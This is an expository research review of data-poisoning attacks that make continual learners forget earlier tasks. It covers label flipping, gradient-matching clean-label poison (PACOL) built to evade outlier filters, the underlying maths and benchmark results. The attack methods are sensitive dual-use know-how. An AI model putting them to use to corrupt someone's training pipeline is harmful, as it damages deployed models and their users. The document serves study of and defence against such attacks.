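# Data poisoning that makes continual learners forget earlier tasks

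## What is continual learning, and what does it mean for a model to forget?

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks with limited or no access to the data from earlier tasks. A model trained this way is called a continual learner. Each task is usually a classification problem with its own training set. For example, the model might first learn to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, then 2s from 3s. When a neural network trains on a new task, its accuracy on earlier tasks tends to collapse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An attacker can cause this collapse deliberately by tampering with the new task's training data, which is called data poisoning.

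The main practical reason for continual learning is its lower cost. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes how practitioners in industry tend to retrain the entire network from scratch periodically, on old and new data together. Training only on the new data would cost far less, but the network then adapts too strongly to that data.

Some forgetting is unsurprising, but its extent surprised researchers. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small parameter changes made while learning a new task would have effects on old tasks that mostly cancelled out. Van de Ven and colleagues credit McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) with first showing that simple networks instead lost most of what they knew after even a little training on different data. The same network can learn both the old and new tasks if training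 mixes their examples, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the forgetting.

### Stability and plasticity

Training adjusts a network's parameters (its weights and biases, often millions of them) in small steps that lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. When the network trains on a new task, the loss is computed only on that task's examples. Errors on an old task don't raise it, so the parameters move away from the values that suited the old task.

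Freezing the parameters would prevent forgetting, but it would also prevent learning. *A continual learning survey* (2019) defines plasticity as the ability to integrate new knowledge, and stability as the ability to retain old knowledge while doing so. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) showed that the two conflict by training one network on several scrambled versions of a digit-recognition problem in turn. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first version. When they penalised changes to all parameters equally, it retained much more of the first version but could not properly learn the second.

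A low forgetting score can be misleading, because a method can achieve it by barely learning new tasks. *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) found that most of the methods it analysed reduced forgetting by heavily favouring stability (retaining old knowledge) over plasticity (learning new tasks).

### Penalising changes to important parameters

A regularization-based method protects parameters unequally. While the network trains on a new task, it minimises

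$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i I_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $\theta_i$ is the current value of parameter $i$, $\theta_i^*$ is its value at the end of the previous task, and $I_i$ is its estimated importance for earlier tasks. Moving a parameter of importance 10 adds a hundred times the penalty of moving one of importance 0.1 by the same distance. A larger coefficient $\lambda$ favours stability over plasticity. The performance of these methods depends heavily on $\lambda$, according to *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad et al., 2023), a paper on poisoning them.

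Methods differ mainly in how they estimate $I_i$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues called theirs elastic weight consolidation (EWC), and they derived it from Bayes' rule. If task A's data are gone, everything those data can still contribute is a probability distribution over parameter values. That distribution is intractable, so they approximated it with a Gaussian centred on $\theta^*$, treating each parameter separately. The width of the Gaussian along each parameter comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

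$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i}\log p(y \mid x, \theta)\right)^2\right]$$

This is the average squared sensitivity of the model's log-probability for a label $y$, given input $x$, to a small change in parameter $i$. Near a minimum of the loss, it matches the curvature, so a high value means even a small move away from $\theta_i^*$ raises the old task's loss sharply. EWC sets $I_i = F_i/2$. The paper compares the penalty to springs that hold each parameter near its old value, with stiffer springs for the parameters that matter more.

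Synaptic intelligence (SI), which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli introduced in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017), measures importance during training instead of at the end. At each step, the gradient of the loss with respect to a parameter, times the change in that parameter, approximates how much that change altered the loss. SI adds these contributions up over the whole task, with the sign reversed so that a drop in loss counts as positive, to get $\omega_i$. It then divides by the squared distance $\Delta_i$ that the parameter travelled:

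$$I_i = \sum_{\text{earlier tasks}} \frac{\omega_i}{\Delta_i^2 + \xi}$$

The small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. Ignoring it, a parameter that lowered the loss by 0.5 while moving 0.1 gets an importance of 50, and one that moved 1 for the same drop gets 0.5. SI avoids the separate computation that EWC needs after each task, and Zenke and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally well on scrambled digits.

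Both methods are old for machine learning but still in use. *Continuous Learning for Children's ASR* (2025) applies both to children's speech recognition, and *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) includes EWC among its approaches to continual training.

### Replaying the past

The other main family of methods reuses examples from earlier tasks. Exemplar replay keeps a small buffer of these examples and mixes them into the training on each new task. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) describes a related method, GEM, which checks whether each proposed parameter update would raise the loss on the stored examples of any earlier task, and if so replaces it with the nearest update that would not. On a sequence of 20 image-classification tasks, GEM's average accuracy rose from 48.7% with 200 stored examples to 65.4% with 5,120.

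Privacy rules or memory limits may forbid storing anything. Generative replay then trains a second model to produce imitations of the old data. Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, another poisoning paper, write the objective of the best-known version, deep generative replay (DGR), as

$$r\,\mathcal{L}(\text{new data}) + (1-r)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{generated data}), \qquad r = 1/\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the number of the current task. By the fifth task, generated data carry 80% of the weight.

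Implementations of generative replay differ in where the labels come from. In the version that van de Ven and Tolias tested in *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), the generator produces only images, and a copy of the classifier saved after the previous task labels them. In *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023) trained a separate generator for each task to produce both images and labels. Neither version keeps the old examples to check against, so the model later trains on any errors from the generator or the saved classifier as if they were real data.

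### Three scenarios and a handful of benchmarks

Van de Ven and Tolias divide continual learning into three types by whether the model is given the task at test time and, if not, whether it must infer it. In task-incremental learning, the model receives each input with a label for its task, and often has a separate output layer for each task. In domain-incremental learning, the inputs change from task to task but the possible answers stay the same, and the model does not have to identify the task. In class-incremental learning, the model must choose among the classes from every task so far, so it must also infer the task.

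In their experiments on five tasks of two digits each, accuracy depended heavily on the scenario. With no protection against forgetting, average accuracy was 87% in the task-incremental scenario, 59% in the domain-incremental one and 20% in the class-incremental one. EWC raised accuracy to 99% in the task-incremental scenario but only to 64% in the domain-incremental one, and it failed in the class-incremental one. DGR exceeded 90% in the domain-incremental scenario. A poisoning experiment on EWC in the domain-incremental or class-incremental scenario therefore starts from a learner that is already forgetting a good deal.

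(The labels need care. Liu and Ditzler call some of their experiments task-incremental even though their model predicts without knowing the task, which does not fit the definition above.)

Most experiments use a few small image collections. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers from Google Street View, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures of objects in 10 and 100 classes. Researchers turn each collection into a sequence of tasks by transforming the images or dividing up the classes.

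| Benchmark | What one task contains | Typical number of tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permuted MNIST | All ten digits, with the pixels shuffled in one fixed random order | 10 or 20 |
| Rotated MNIST | All ten digits, turned by one fixed angle | 5 or 20 |
| Split MNIST | Two digits, such as 0 and 1 | 5 |
| Split SVHN | Two digits from house numbers | 5 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | Two kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and cars | 5 |
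| Split CIFAR-100 | Five or ten kinds of object | 20 or 10 |

Researchers still use these sequences. *Information-Theoretic Dual Memory System for Continual Learning* (2025) uses 20 tasks each of permuted and rotated MNIST and five tasks of split CIFAR-10. The sequences are easy compared with what deployed models learn.

Chance accuracy depends on how many classes the model chooses among. A model that guesses between two digits is right half the time, and one that guesses among ten is right a tenth of the time. When Zenke and colleagues trained on split MNIST without the synaptic intelligence (SI) penalty, with a separate output layer for each two-digit task, accuracy on the first two tasks ended at about 50%. This is complete forgetting, because guessing would do as well.

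### Measuring what was lost

The usual measure of forgetting is backward transfer (BWT), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after the model has finished training on task $i$, and let $T$ be the number of tasks. Then

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change in a model's accuracy on earlier tasks, measured from just after it learned each one to the end of the sequence. Suppose a model learns three tasks. It scores 90% on the first and 88% on the second just after learning each, but 70% and 80% after learning the third. The changes are −20 and −8 points, so BWT is −14 points. The third task is not counted because no training followed it. A negative BWT indicates forgetting, while a positive one means that later training improved average accuracy on the earlier tasks.

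On 20 tasks of rotated MNIST, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured a BWT of −8 points for an unprotected network after one pass through each task's data, and −40 points after five passes. With GEM, the figures were +5 and −2, respectively. BWT therefore depends on the amount of training on each new task as well as on the method.

Because BWT is an average, it can hide the damage from an attack on one task. A drop of 28 points on one earlier task and none on the other would also give a BWT of −14. In a sequence of ten tasks, a 45-point drop in accuracy on a single earlier task lowers BWT by only 5 points. For such attacks, accuracy on the targeted task is a better measure.

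BWT also doesn't measure how much the model learned in the first place. *MANGO* (2026) reports a BWT of +0.5 points on CIFAR-100 for a replay method called ER-ACE, and attributes this to cautious updates that lower accuracy. *Continual Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2023) lists several variants of the formula, some of which average over the whole task sequence instead of comparing only with its end. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) extends the idea of backward transfer beyond model parameters to language models that keep an external memory, and measures how later changes to the memory affect earlier tasks.

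### The vocabulary of poisoning

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes or adds training data so that a victim who trains on it in the normal way gets a model that serves the attacker's purpose. Abbasi and colleagues describe this formally as two nested optimization problems. In the inner problem, the victim finds the parameters that minimise the loss on the poisoned data. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poison so that those parameters do the most harm. In continual learning, the attacker can poison one task to harm another. The target task is the earlier task whose knowledge the attacker wants to erase or alter, and the poisoned task, usually a later one, is the task whose data the attacker changes.

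Label flipping gives training examples wrong labels, such as labeling a picture of a 3 as a 7. It is simple, but a person who compares the picture with its label can catch it. Clean-label poisoning leaves every label correct and slightly changes the inputs. To keep these changes inconspicuous, the attacker limits them with a perturbation bound, ε. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 lets the attacker make any pixel lighter or darker by at most a tenth of the full range. Abbasi and colleagues used bounds of 0.1 and 0.3, the second of which allows large changes.

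A backdoor is behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Kang and colleagues contrast this with ordinary poisoning, which aims to spoil predictions on normal inputs and needs no trigger at test time. A test on clean data can reveal ordinary poisoning but will usually miss a backdoor.

The poison rate is the share of training data that the attacker changes or adds, and it is hard to interpret without knowing whether that share is of one task or of the whole stream. In one experiment, Abbasi and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into five equal tasks and poisoned the last. Poisoning all of that task's data affects 20% of the stream, and poisoning a tenth of it affects 2%.

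Attackers also differ in what they know. In Liu and Ditzler's scheme, a white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and has the data of both the target task and the task to be poisoned. A grey-box attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters, and a black-box attacker knows neither. An attacker without the parameters trains a surrogate model on other examples of the target task and designs the poison against it. These names don't fully specify what an attacker knows. Even the white-box attacker in this scheme cannot see EWC's importance values or DGR's generator. The attacker in *BrainWash* can read the parameters but has no data from earlier tasks and does not know which continual-learning method the victim uses.

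## Why can training data for a new task damage an old one?

A little calculus gives the damage that one training step does. Write $L_A$ for the loss on old task A, $L_B$ for the loss on new task B, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ for their gradients (a gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest). A step of gradient descent on the new data moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\, g_B$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the step is small, the old loss changes by

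$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\; g_A \cdot g_B$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. The step lowers both losses if the dot product is positive, but raises the old loss while lowering the new one if it is negative. Suppose a model has two parameters, with $g_A = (2, 1)$ and $g_B = (-1, 0.5)$. The dot product is −1.5, so a step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the old loss by about 0.015.

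Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, call the positive case transfer and the negative case interference. They define both for pairs of examples, but the derivation also holds for tasks or whole data distributions, as *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) notes.

Even clean data for a new task can interfere with an old one. When old and new classes share one set of outputs, training on a new-class image lowers the scores of the old classes. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) proves that the part of the update that lowers these scores lies entirely in directions to which the old task is sensitive. An attacker therefore only has to strengthen an existing effect.

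An attacker can damage an old task directly by flipping the labels of old images and slipping them into a later task's training data. Suppose a two-class model gives an old image of class 1 probability $p$ of belonging to that class, and $\nabla z$ is the gradient of the score behind that probability. The usual cross-entropy loss then has gradient $-(1-p)\nabla z$ under the correct label and $p\,\nabla z$ under the wrong one. The dot product of the two is $-p(1-p)\lVert\nabla z\rVert^2$, which is never positive, so training on the mislabelled image undoes what the model learned from the correct label. The wrong-label gradient grows relative to the correct one as $p$ rises, and at $p = 0.99$ it is 99 times as long. Liu and Ditzler call the wrong-label gradient the malicious gradient, and their clean-label attack imitates it with altered images from the new task.

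### Curvature does most of the damage to a well-learned task

At the end of training on task A, $g_A$ is close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no harm from the first step on task B. The harm builds up afterwards. Once the parameters have moved a distance $\delta$ from the old minimum, the old gradient is roughly $H_A\delta$, where $H_A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss (its curvature). Further steps in the same direction then run against this gradient. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, give the total as

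$$L_A(\theta) - L_A(\theta^*) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H_A\,\delta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. Forgetting therefore depends on how sharply the old loss curves and how far the new task moves the parameters.

They tested this on permuted MNIST by changing training settings such as dropout and the learning rate, some of which lead to flatter minima. Compared with using the flattening settings for both tasks, forgetting of the first task was about three times as large when only the first task used them, nearly eight times as large when only the second did, and about 12 times as large when neither did. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies the same bound to fine-tuning on safety tasks. It reports lower curvature for the SaferDialogues dataset, which also showed less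 forgetting than the other safety tasks.

The gradient of the old task's loss is never exactly zero. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured how much the slope and curvature of the old loss each contributed to the estimated damage 20 steps into the new task. In small networks that had learned the old task to 97–99% accuracy on average, the slope accounted for 25–35% of the damage in task-incremental learning and 10–12% in domain-incremental learning, and curvature accounted for the rest. In a network that had reached only 78% accuracy, the slope's share rose to 57% and 23%, respectively. A half-learned task is therefore more exposed to first-order damage from the first step.

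Kwapong also found that the length of the vector $H_A g_B$ early in training predicted fairly well which pairs of well-learned tasks would show more forgetting, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 (1 would be a perfect ranking). This vector is long when the new data push the parameters in directions where the old loss curves sharply. With clean data, the direction depends largely on chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat the movement as random relative to the old task's curvature, and conclude that their upper bound will usually be loose in a large network. That reasoning fails against an attacker, who can choose data that push the parameters in the sharply curved directions.

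### A penalty reduces the damage from clean and poisoned data alike

Suppose the penalty of a regularization-based method copied the shape of the old loss perfectly, scaled by $\lambda$. Its gradient would be $\lambda g_A$, and one step would change the old loss by

$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\,\left(g_A \cdot g_B + \lambda\lVert g_A\rVert^2\right)$$

The second term always acts to reduce the old loss, but it is close to zero when training on the new task begins, so the penalty has little effect until the parameters have moved. They stop where the gradients of the penalty and the new loss balance, and data that produce larger gradients move that point further from where the parameters started.

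A one-parameter example, the present author's own, puts numbers on this. Let the old loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4\cdot\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0$. Let the new loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - m)^2$, which is lowest at a value $m$ that depends on the new data. The penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\lambda\cdot 4\cdot\theta^2$. Setting the derivative of the new loss plus the penalty to zero gives

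$$\theta - m + 4\lambda\theta = 0, \qquad \theta = \frac{m}{1 + 4\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, training on a clean task with $m = 1$ ends at $\theta = 0.2$, where the old loss is 0.08. If poison moves $m$ to 5, training ends at $\theta = 1$, where the old loss is 2.0.

| $\lambda$ | Clean task ($m=1$): final $\theta$ | Clean task: old loss | Poisoned task ($m=5$): final $\theta$ | Poisoned task: old loss |
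| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 5 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.007 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

Raising $\lambda$ to 4 cuts the poisoned old loss to about 0.17, but the clean task then moves $\theta$ only to about 0.06, although the best value for that task is 1. The poison does 25 times as much damage as the clean data in every row because the penalty shrinks both movements by the same factor. An infinite penalty would stop the poison completely, but it would also stop all learning. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) describes rejecting a suspicious task as this extreme case, in which the update freezes.

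A perturbation bound limits how far the attacker can move $m$, and so does the poison rate. If $m$ is the average of one value per training example, the attacker can raise it from 1 to 5 by moving every example by 4, or a tenth of them by 40. An attacker who may change only a tenth of the examples, by at most 4 each, gets $m$ to just 1.4. (In a real network the link between pixels and parameters is much less direct, so a small ε does not guarantee a small effect.)

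The penalty in this example has exactly the right shape, but EWC only approximates that shape. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, identifies a further weakness in common implementations, which compute importance from the loss gradients of old examples under their true labels. An example that the model fits well has a tiny gradient, so it adds little to the importance values, even though later training can still make the model forget it. Raising the model's confidence in the correct answer from 90% to 99% cuts an example's contribution about a hundredfold, other things being equal. Removing this weighting improved accuracy on ImageNet-R, an image-classification benchmark, by 2 percentage points over EWC. Wiest did not test poisoned data, but the penalty would do little to stop an attacker from changing parameters that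 matter mainly to well-fitted examples.

Gradients can still conflict under a penalty such as EWC. *Affect and Effect* (2026), which applies continual learning to emotion recognition from brain recordings, found that interference between successive tasks persisted with EWC. Some methods instead remove the conflicting part of each update. Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* that making an update perpendicular to the stored gradients of old tasks removes the first-order damage to them. This leaves the damage from curvature, which grows with the square of the learning rate.

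### The attacker's problem has two levels

For a continual learner, the two nested problems of a poisoning attack are

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}}\; L_{\text{target}}\big(\hat\theta(\delta)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \big[\,L_{\text{new}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{new}} + \delta) + \lambda R(\theta)\,\big]$$

Here $\delta$ now stands for the changes to the new task's data $D_{\text{new}}$, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance those that move no pixel by more than ε. $R$ is the victim's penalty. For a replay method, the loss on replayed examples takes its place. The outer loss can cover one target task or all earlier ones. An attacker could also pursue a different goal, such as preventing the model from learning the new task, but *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) says that earlier attacks on continual learners all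 aimed at forgetting. (Backdoor attacks, some of which predate it, fit that description poorly.)

In the one-parameter example, the inner problem has the solution $\theta = m/(1+4\lambda)$, and the attacker picks the largest $m$ allowed. A neural network has no such formula. To improve the poison, the attacker must calculate how a small change to one image would alter the parameters at the end of training, which requires differentiating through every training step. Ten passes through 10,000 images in batches of 100 take 1,000 steps, and each improvement to the poison changes the whole run. Abbasi and colleagues call the exact problem intractable for deep networks.

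Hu and Duan set up a contest in which the attacker tries to raise the total loss over all tasks so far and the defender tries to lower it. Neither side can compute that loss, because both see only the current task's data. For random noise that averages to zero, Hu and Duan derive an approximation that is exact when their training loss is quadratic. It combines the same quantities as the one-parameter example: the effect of the data on the new task's gradient, divided by the sum of the new task's curvature and the penalty, and weighted by the curvature of all the tasks so far. The attacker's best strategy is to concentrate the noise on the features to which this product is most sensitive.

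Published attacks therefore use approximations. Abbasi and colleagues simulate one step of the victim's training at a time, and Liu and Ditzler match gradients instead of solving the problem. The damage they measure is thus a lower limit on what the best possible poison could do under the same conditions.

### The trainer may have no way to see the damage

Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, argue that regularization-based methods leave a gap in monitoring. The trainer has discarded the old data, so they can check only accuracy on the current task before release. Poisoned data that doesn't lower this accuracy passes the check, however much it harms an earlier task.

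This would not work in the one-parameter example. With $\lambda = 1$, the poison raises the final new-task loss from 0.32 to 8, which a trainer would notice. An attacker has more options in a large network, because many different settings of its parameters fit the new task equally well. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that, with so many solutions to the new task, there is probably a good one close to the old task's solution. But other solutions that fit the new task can ruin the old one, and the trainer cannot use the same check to distinguish them from the harmless ones.

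How easily a trainer can detect forgetting depends on how much old data they may keep. If they may save 50 labelled test images from each task, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% means about 15 more errors, which is hard to miss. A fall of two points means one more error and would pass unnoticed. Exemplar replay already stores old examples that could serve as such a test, but the model may do better on them than on the rest of the old task because it has trained on them repeatedly.

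Kwapong tested warning signals for forgetting that need no old data, only a small stored summary of the old task's gradient and its 20 strongest directions of curvature. In task-incremental learning, where forgetting was slow, a signal from this summary ranked runs by later forgetting with correlations of 0.70 to 0.81, compared with 0.33 to 0.58 for the size of the EWC penalty. When forgetting was fast, the summary went out of date within a few steps, and the EWC penalty predicted forgetting as well as the signal or better. Kwapong used only clean data, so it is unknown whether these signals would detect poison, particularly from an attacker who knew about them.

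The delay between the damage and its discovery makes the gap worse. The attacker acts before or during training on the new task, and the model loses the old knowledge during that training. The loss can be very quick. In one of Kwapong's runs, with no attacker, accuracy on the old task fell from 99% to about 16% while the network learned the new task within tens of steps. But users see the errors only when someone next gives the model an input from the old task, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues observe that a task may not come up again for a long time.

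By then the model may have trained on several more tasks, and the penalty may be holding the parameters near their damaged values. In the one-parameter example, the poisoned task leaves $\theta$ at 1. If the method now anchors its penalty there, training on a later clean task with $m = 1$ doesn't move $\theta$, and the old loss stays at 2.0. If the method instead keeps a separate penalty for each task, anchored at the value $\theta$ had when that task ended, training on the same clean task brings $\theta$ back to about 0.33 and the old loss down to 0.22.

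## How can an attacker make a model forget one chosen task?

The simplest way to make a model forget a chosen task is to put mislabelled examples of it into a later task's training data. In the version that Liu and Ditzler tested, which involves no optimization, the attacker takes a random sample of images from the target task, changes each label to another class, and adds the images to the later task's data.

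Label flipping is an old attack on ordinary training, where a few wrong labels usually do little damage because correctly labelled examples of the same classes far outnumber them. A continual learner may no longer have those correct examples, so the mislabelled images can be the only real examples of the target task in its training data. Only the penalty or the replayed data then counteracts them. Liu and Ditzler say that label flipping does much more damage in continual learning than in offline training, but their tables include no offline model for comparison.

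The experiments used sequences of five tasks, with task 1 as the target, and poisoned 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data for tasks 4 and 5. If all five tasks are the same size, the highest rate is 2% of all the training data. The experiments on rotated MNIST covered three regularization-based methods: EWC, SI and online EWC, which keeps one running set of importance values instead of a separate set for each task. They also covered deep generative replay (DGR), which was tested on split MNIST, split SVHN and split CIFAR-10 as well.

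With EWC on rotated MNIST, label flipping cut accuracy on task 1 from 63% to 61% at the 1% rate, 41% at 3% and 33% at 5%. With DGR, accuracy fell from 93% to 50%, 22% and 17% at the same rates.

Accuracy on task 1 fell by 44 points with DGR, which is surprising given how little weight the poison carries. By task 5, generated data make up 80% of the training objective and new data the other 20%. If the generator reproduces the four old tasks in equal shares, imitations of task 1 carry 20% of the weight. Poisoning 1% of the new data gives the mislabelled images only 0.2%, a hundredth of the weight of those imitations.

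Liu and Ditzler conclude that DGR is more vulnerable than the regularization-based methods. The comparison isn't well controlled, because they used a convolutional network with DGR and a plain multi-layer network with the others. DGR also started with higher accuracy, but that can't fully explain its larger drop, because it ended with lower accuracy than the others.

Label flipping was fairly selective. With DGR on rotated MNIST at the 5% rate, accuracy on task 2 fell 8 points, while accuracy on tasks 3, 4 and 5 stayed within a point of the clean run. But accuracy on task 5 fell by about 6 points with EWC and 7 with online EWC. Task 5 was the newest task, so a trainer could have checked for this drop even after discarding all the old data.

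"Forgetting" may be the wrong word for some of this damage. On split MNIST, label flipping at the 5% rate reduced DGR's accuracy on task 1 (telling 0s from 1s) to 4%. The model might have learned from the false labels to swap the two digits, or it might have labeled both as digits from later tasks. The accuracy figure doesn't show which happened, but the difference would matter to anyone trying to repair the model.

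### Imitating wrong labels with correct ones

Label flipping leaves two kinds of evidence in the training data: images that don't belong to the new task, and labels that don't match their images. Li and Ditzler (2022), in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks*, designed an attack that leaves neither. The attacker adds no old images and changes no labels, but slightly alters some of the new task's images. *PACOL*, from 2023, extends this attack. (Li and Liu are the same person: the title page of *PACOL* prints the surname as Liu.)

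The idea comes from comparing a single training step under each attack. With label flipping, the step is

$$\theta \;\rightarrow\; \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}} - \eta\, g_{\text{flip}}$$

where $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient from the clean new data and $g_{\text{flip}}$ is the gradient from the mislabelled old images. If the attacker instead adds altered new images with correct labels, their gradient $g_{\text{adv}}$ takes the place of $g_{\text{flip}}$. The training step depends on the poison only through this gradient. If the two gradients are equal, the parameters end up in the same place and the model loses the same old knowledge, even though the images look nothing like those of the target task.

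The attacker therefore looks for altered images $X^{\text{adv}}$ that make the gradients match:

$$\min_{X^{\text{adv}}}\; d\Big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(f(X^{\text{adv}};\theta),\, Y_{\text{new}}\big),\;\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(f(X_{\text{old}};\theta),\, Y_{\text{flip}}\big)\Big)$$

subject to the perturbation bound. Here $f$ is the model, $Y_{\text{new}}$ are the correct labels of the new images, $X_{\text{old}}$ are images from the target task, $Y_{\text{flip}}$ are their false labels, and $d$ measures the distance between the two gradients. This avoids the expensive two-level problem: Li and Ditzler generated a batch of 500 poisoned images in about 1.8 seconds on a GPU.

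Li and Ditzler set $d$ to cosine similarity, which compares only the gradients' directions. *PACOL* uses cosine similarity for split SVHN and split CIFAR-10, but for the MNIST sequences it uses squared Euclidean distance, which also compares the gradients' lengths.

In the two-parameter example from earlier, the old task's gradient was $(2, 1)$ and the new task's was $(-1, 0.5)$. Suppose mislabelled old images have gradient $(-2, -1)$. Its cosine similarity with the clean new gradient is 0.6. If the attacker alters the new images so that their gradient becomes $(-1, -0.5)$, the similarity rises to 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the clean gradient raises the old loss by 0.015, the altered one by 0.025 and the mislabelled one by 0.05. The altered gradient has the same direction as the mislabelled one but is half as long, so it raises the old loss by only half as much.

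The difference in length can be much larger in practice. The wrong-label gradient is long when the model knows the old task well, while a correctly labelled new image tends to have a short gradient once the model has learned to classify it. The perturbation bound limits how much the attacker can reduce this difference.

The labels also limit how closely the gradients can match. Training on a 0 mislabelled as a 1 directly raises the model's score for "1". A correctly labelled 8 can't do this, however much the attacker alters it, because the usual cross-entropy loss raises the score of an example's own label and lowers all the others. So when the old and new classes differ but share one set of outputs, the gradients can't match exactly in the last layer. The attack may not need an exact match, since lowering the scores of the old classes is one way to cause forgetting.

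The match holds only at the parameter values for which the attacker computed it, and training soon changes those values. *PACOL* addresses this by alternating between adjusting the images and training a copy of the model on them, so that the poison works at several points in training. The derivation also leaves out any penalty or replayed data the victim uses, so experiments are needed to test whether the attack still works against them.

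### How much damage gradient matching does

Li and Ditzler tested the 2022 attack on EWC, online EWC and SI. The attacker had full access to the model's parameters and poisoned 5% to 20% of the data in every task after the first, with ε at 0.1. One task sequence was MNIST Fellowship, in which the model learns handwritten digits, then items of clothing, then handwritten characters from the KMNIST dataset.

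At the 15% rate, accuracy on the digits fell from 67% to 53% with EWC, from 69% to 55% with online EWC and from 66% to 55% with SI. Accuracy on the other two tasks changed by less than 2 points. Label flipping at the lower rate of 10% left accuracy on the digits below 5% with all three methods. (The paper also gives results at 20%, but those for EWC and online EWC are identical to the last digit, apparently a copying slip.)

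On rotated MNIST, EWC lost 6 points on the first task at the 20% rate, compared with 10 for online EWC and 14 for SI. Li and Ditzler suggest that EWC held up better because it keeps separate importance values for each task, which could stop the parameters from drifting far from the first task's solution. The one-parameter example with a separate penalty for each task behaved this way. Li and Ditzler did not test this explanation, and the three methods also used different penalty strengths.

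The attack in *PACOL* (2023) did more damage than Li and Ditzler's 2022 attack while using less poisoned data. On the first task of rotated MNIST, SI lost 3 points when the 2022 attack poisoned 5% of all four later tasks, and 12 points when the 2023 attack poisoned 5% of only two. The penalty strengths changed between the papers, so the improved attack may not account for the whole difference.

The table gives accuracy on task 1 at the end of training in the 2023 experiments, averaged over ten runs. The bound ε was 0.1 for the regularization-based methods and about 0.06 for DGR.

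| Method and benchmark | Poison rate in tasks 4 and 5 | Clean | PACOL, white-box | PACOL, grey-box | PACOL, black-box | Label flipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EWC, rotated MNIST | 5% | 63.2 | 55.7 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 33.0 |
| Online EWC, rotated MNIST | 5% | 64.8 | 52.3 | 56.9 | 59.2 | 32.4 |
| SI, rotated MNIST | 5% | 54.5 | 42.4 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 21.4 |
| DGR, rotated MNIST | 5% | 93.3 | 83.4 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 16.5 |
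| DGR, split MNIST | 5% | 87.1 | 65.7 | 66.7 | 63.7 | 4.3 |
| DGR, split SVHN | 5% | 71.0 | 59.8 | 61.8 | 58.8 | 14.7 |
| DGR, split CIFAR-10 | 3% | 78.3 | 76.3 | 75.2 | 76.2 | 71.9 |

At the 5% rate, white-box PACOL did between about an eighth and two fifths as much damage as label flipping. But its poison is harder to find. Most of the outlier filters Liu and Ditzler tried caught far fewer PACOL images than mislabelled ones.

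PACOL did the most damage on split MNIST, where poisoning 1% of the data for tasks 4 and 5 lowered accuracy on task 1 by 15 points. Poisoning 5% lowered it by only another 6 points. The attack worked even though split MNIST is one of the benchmarks where old and new classes differ, which creates a mismatch in the last layer.

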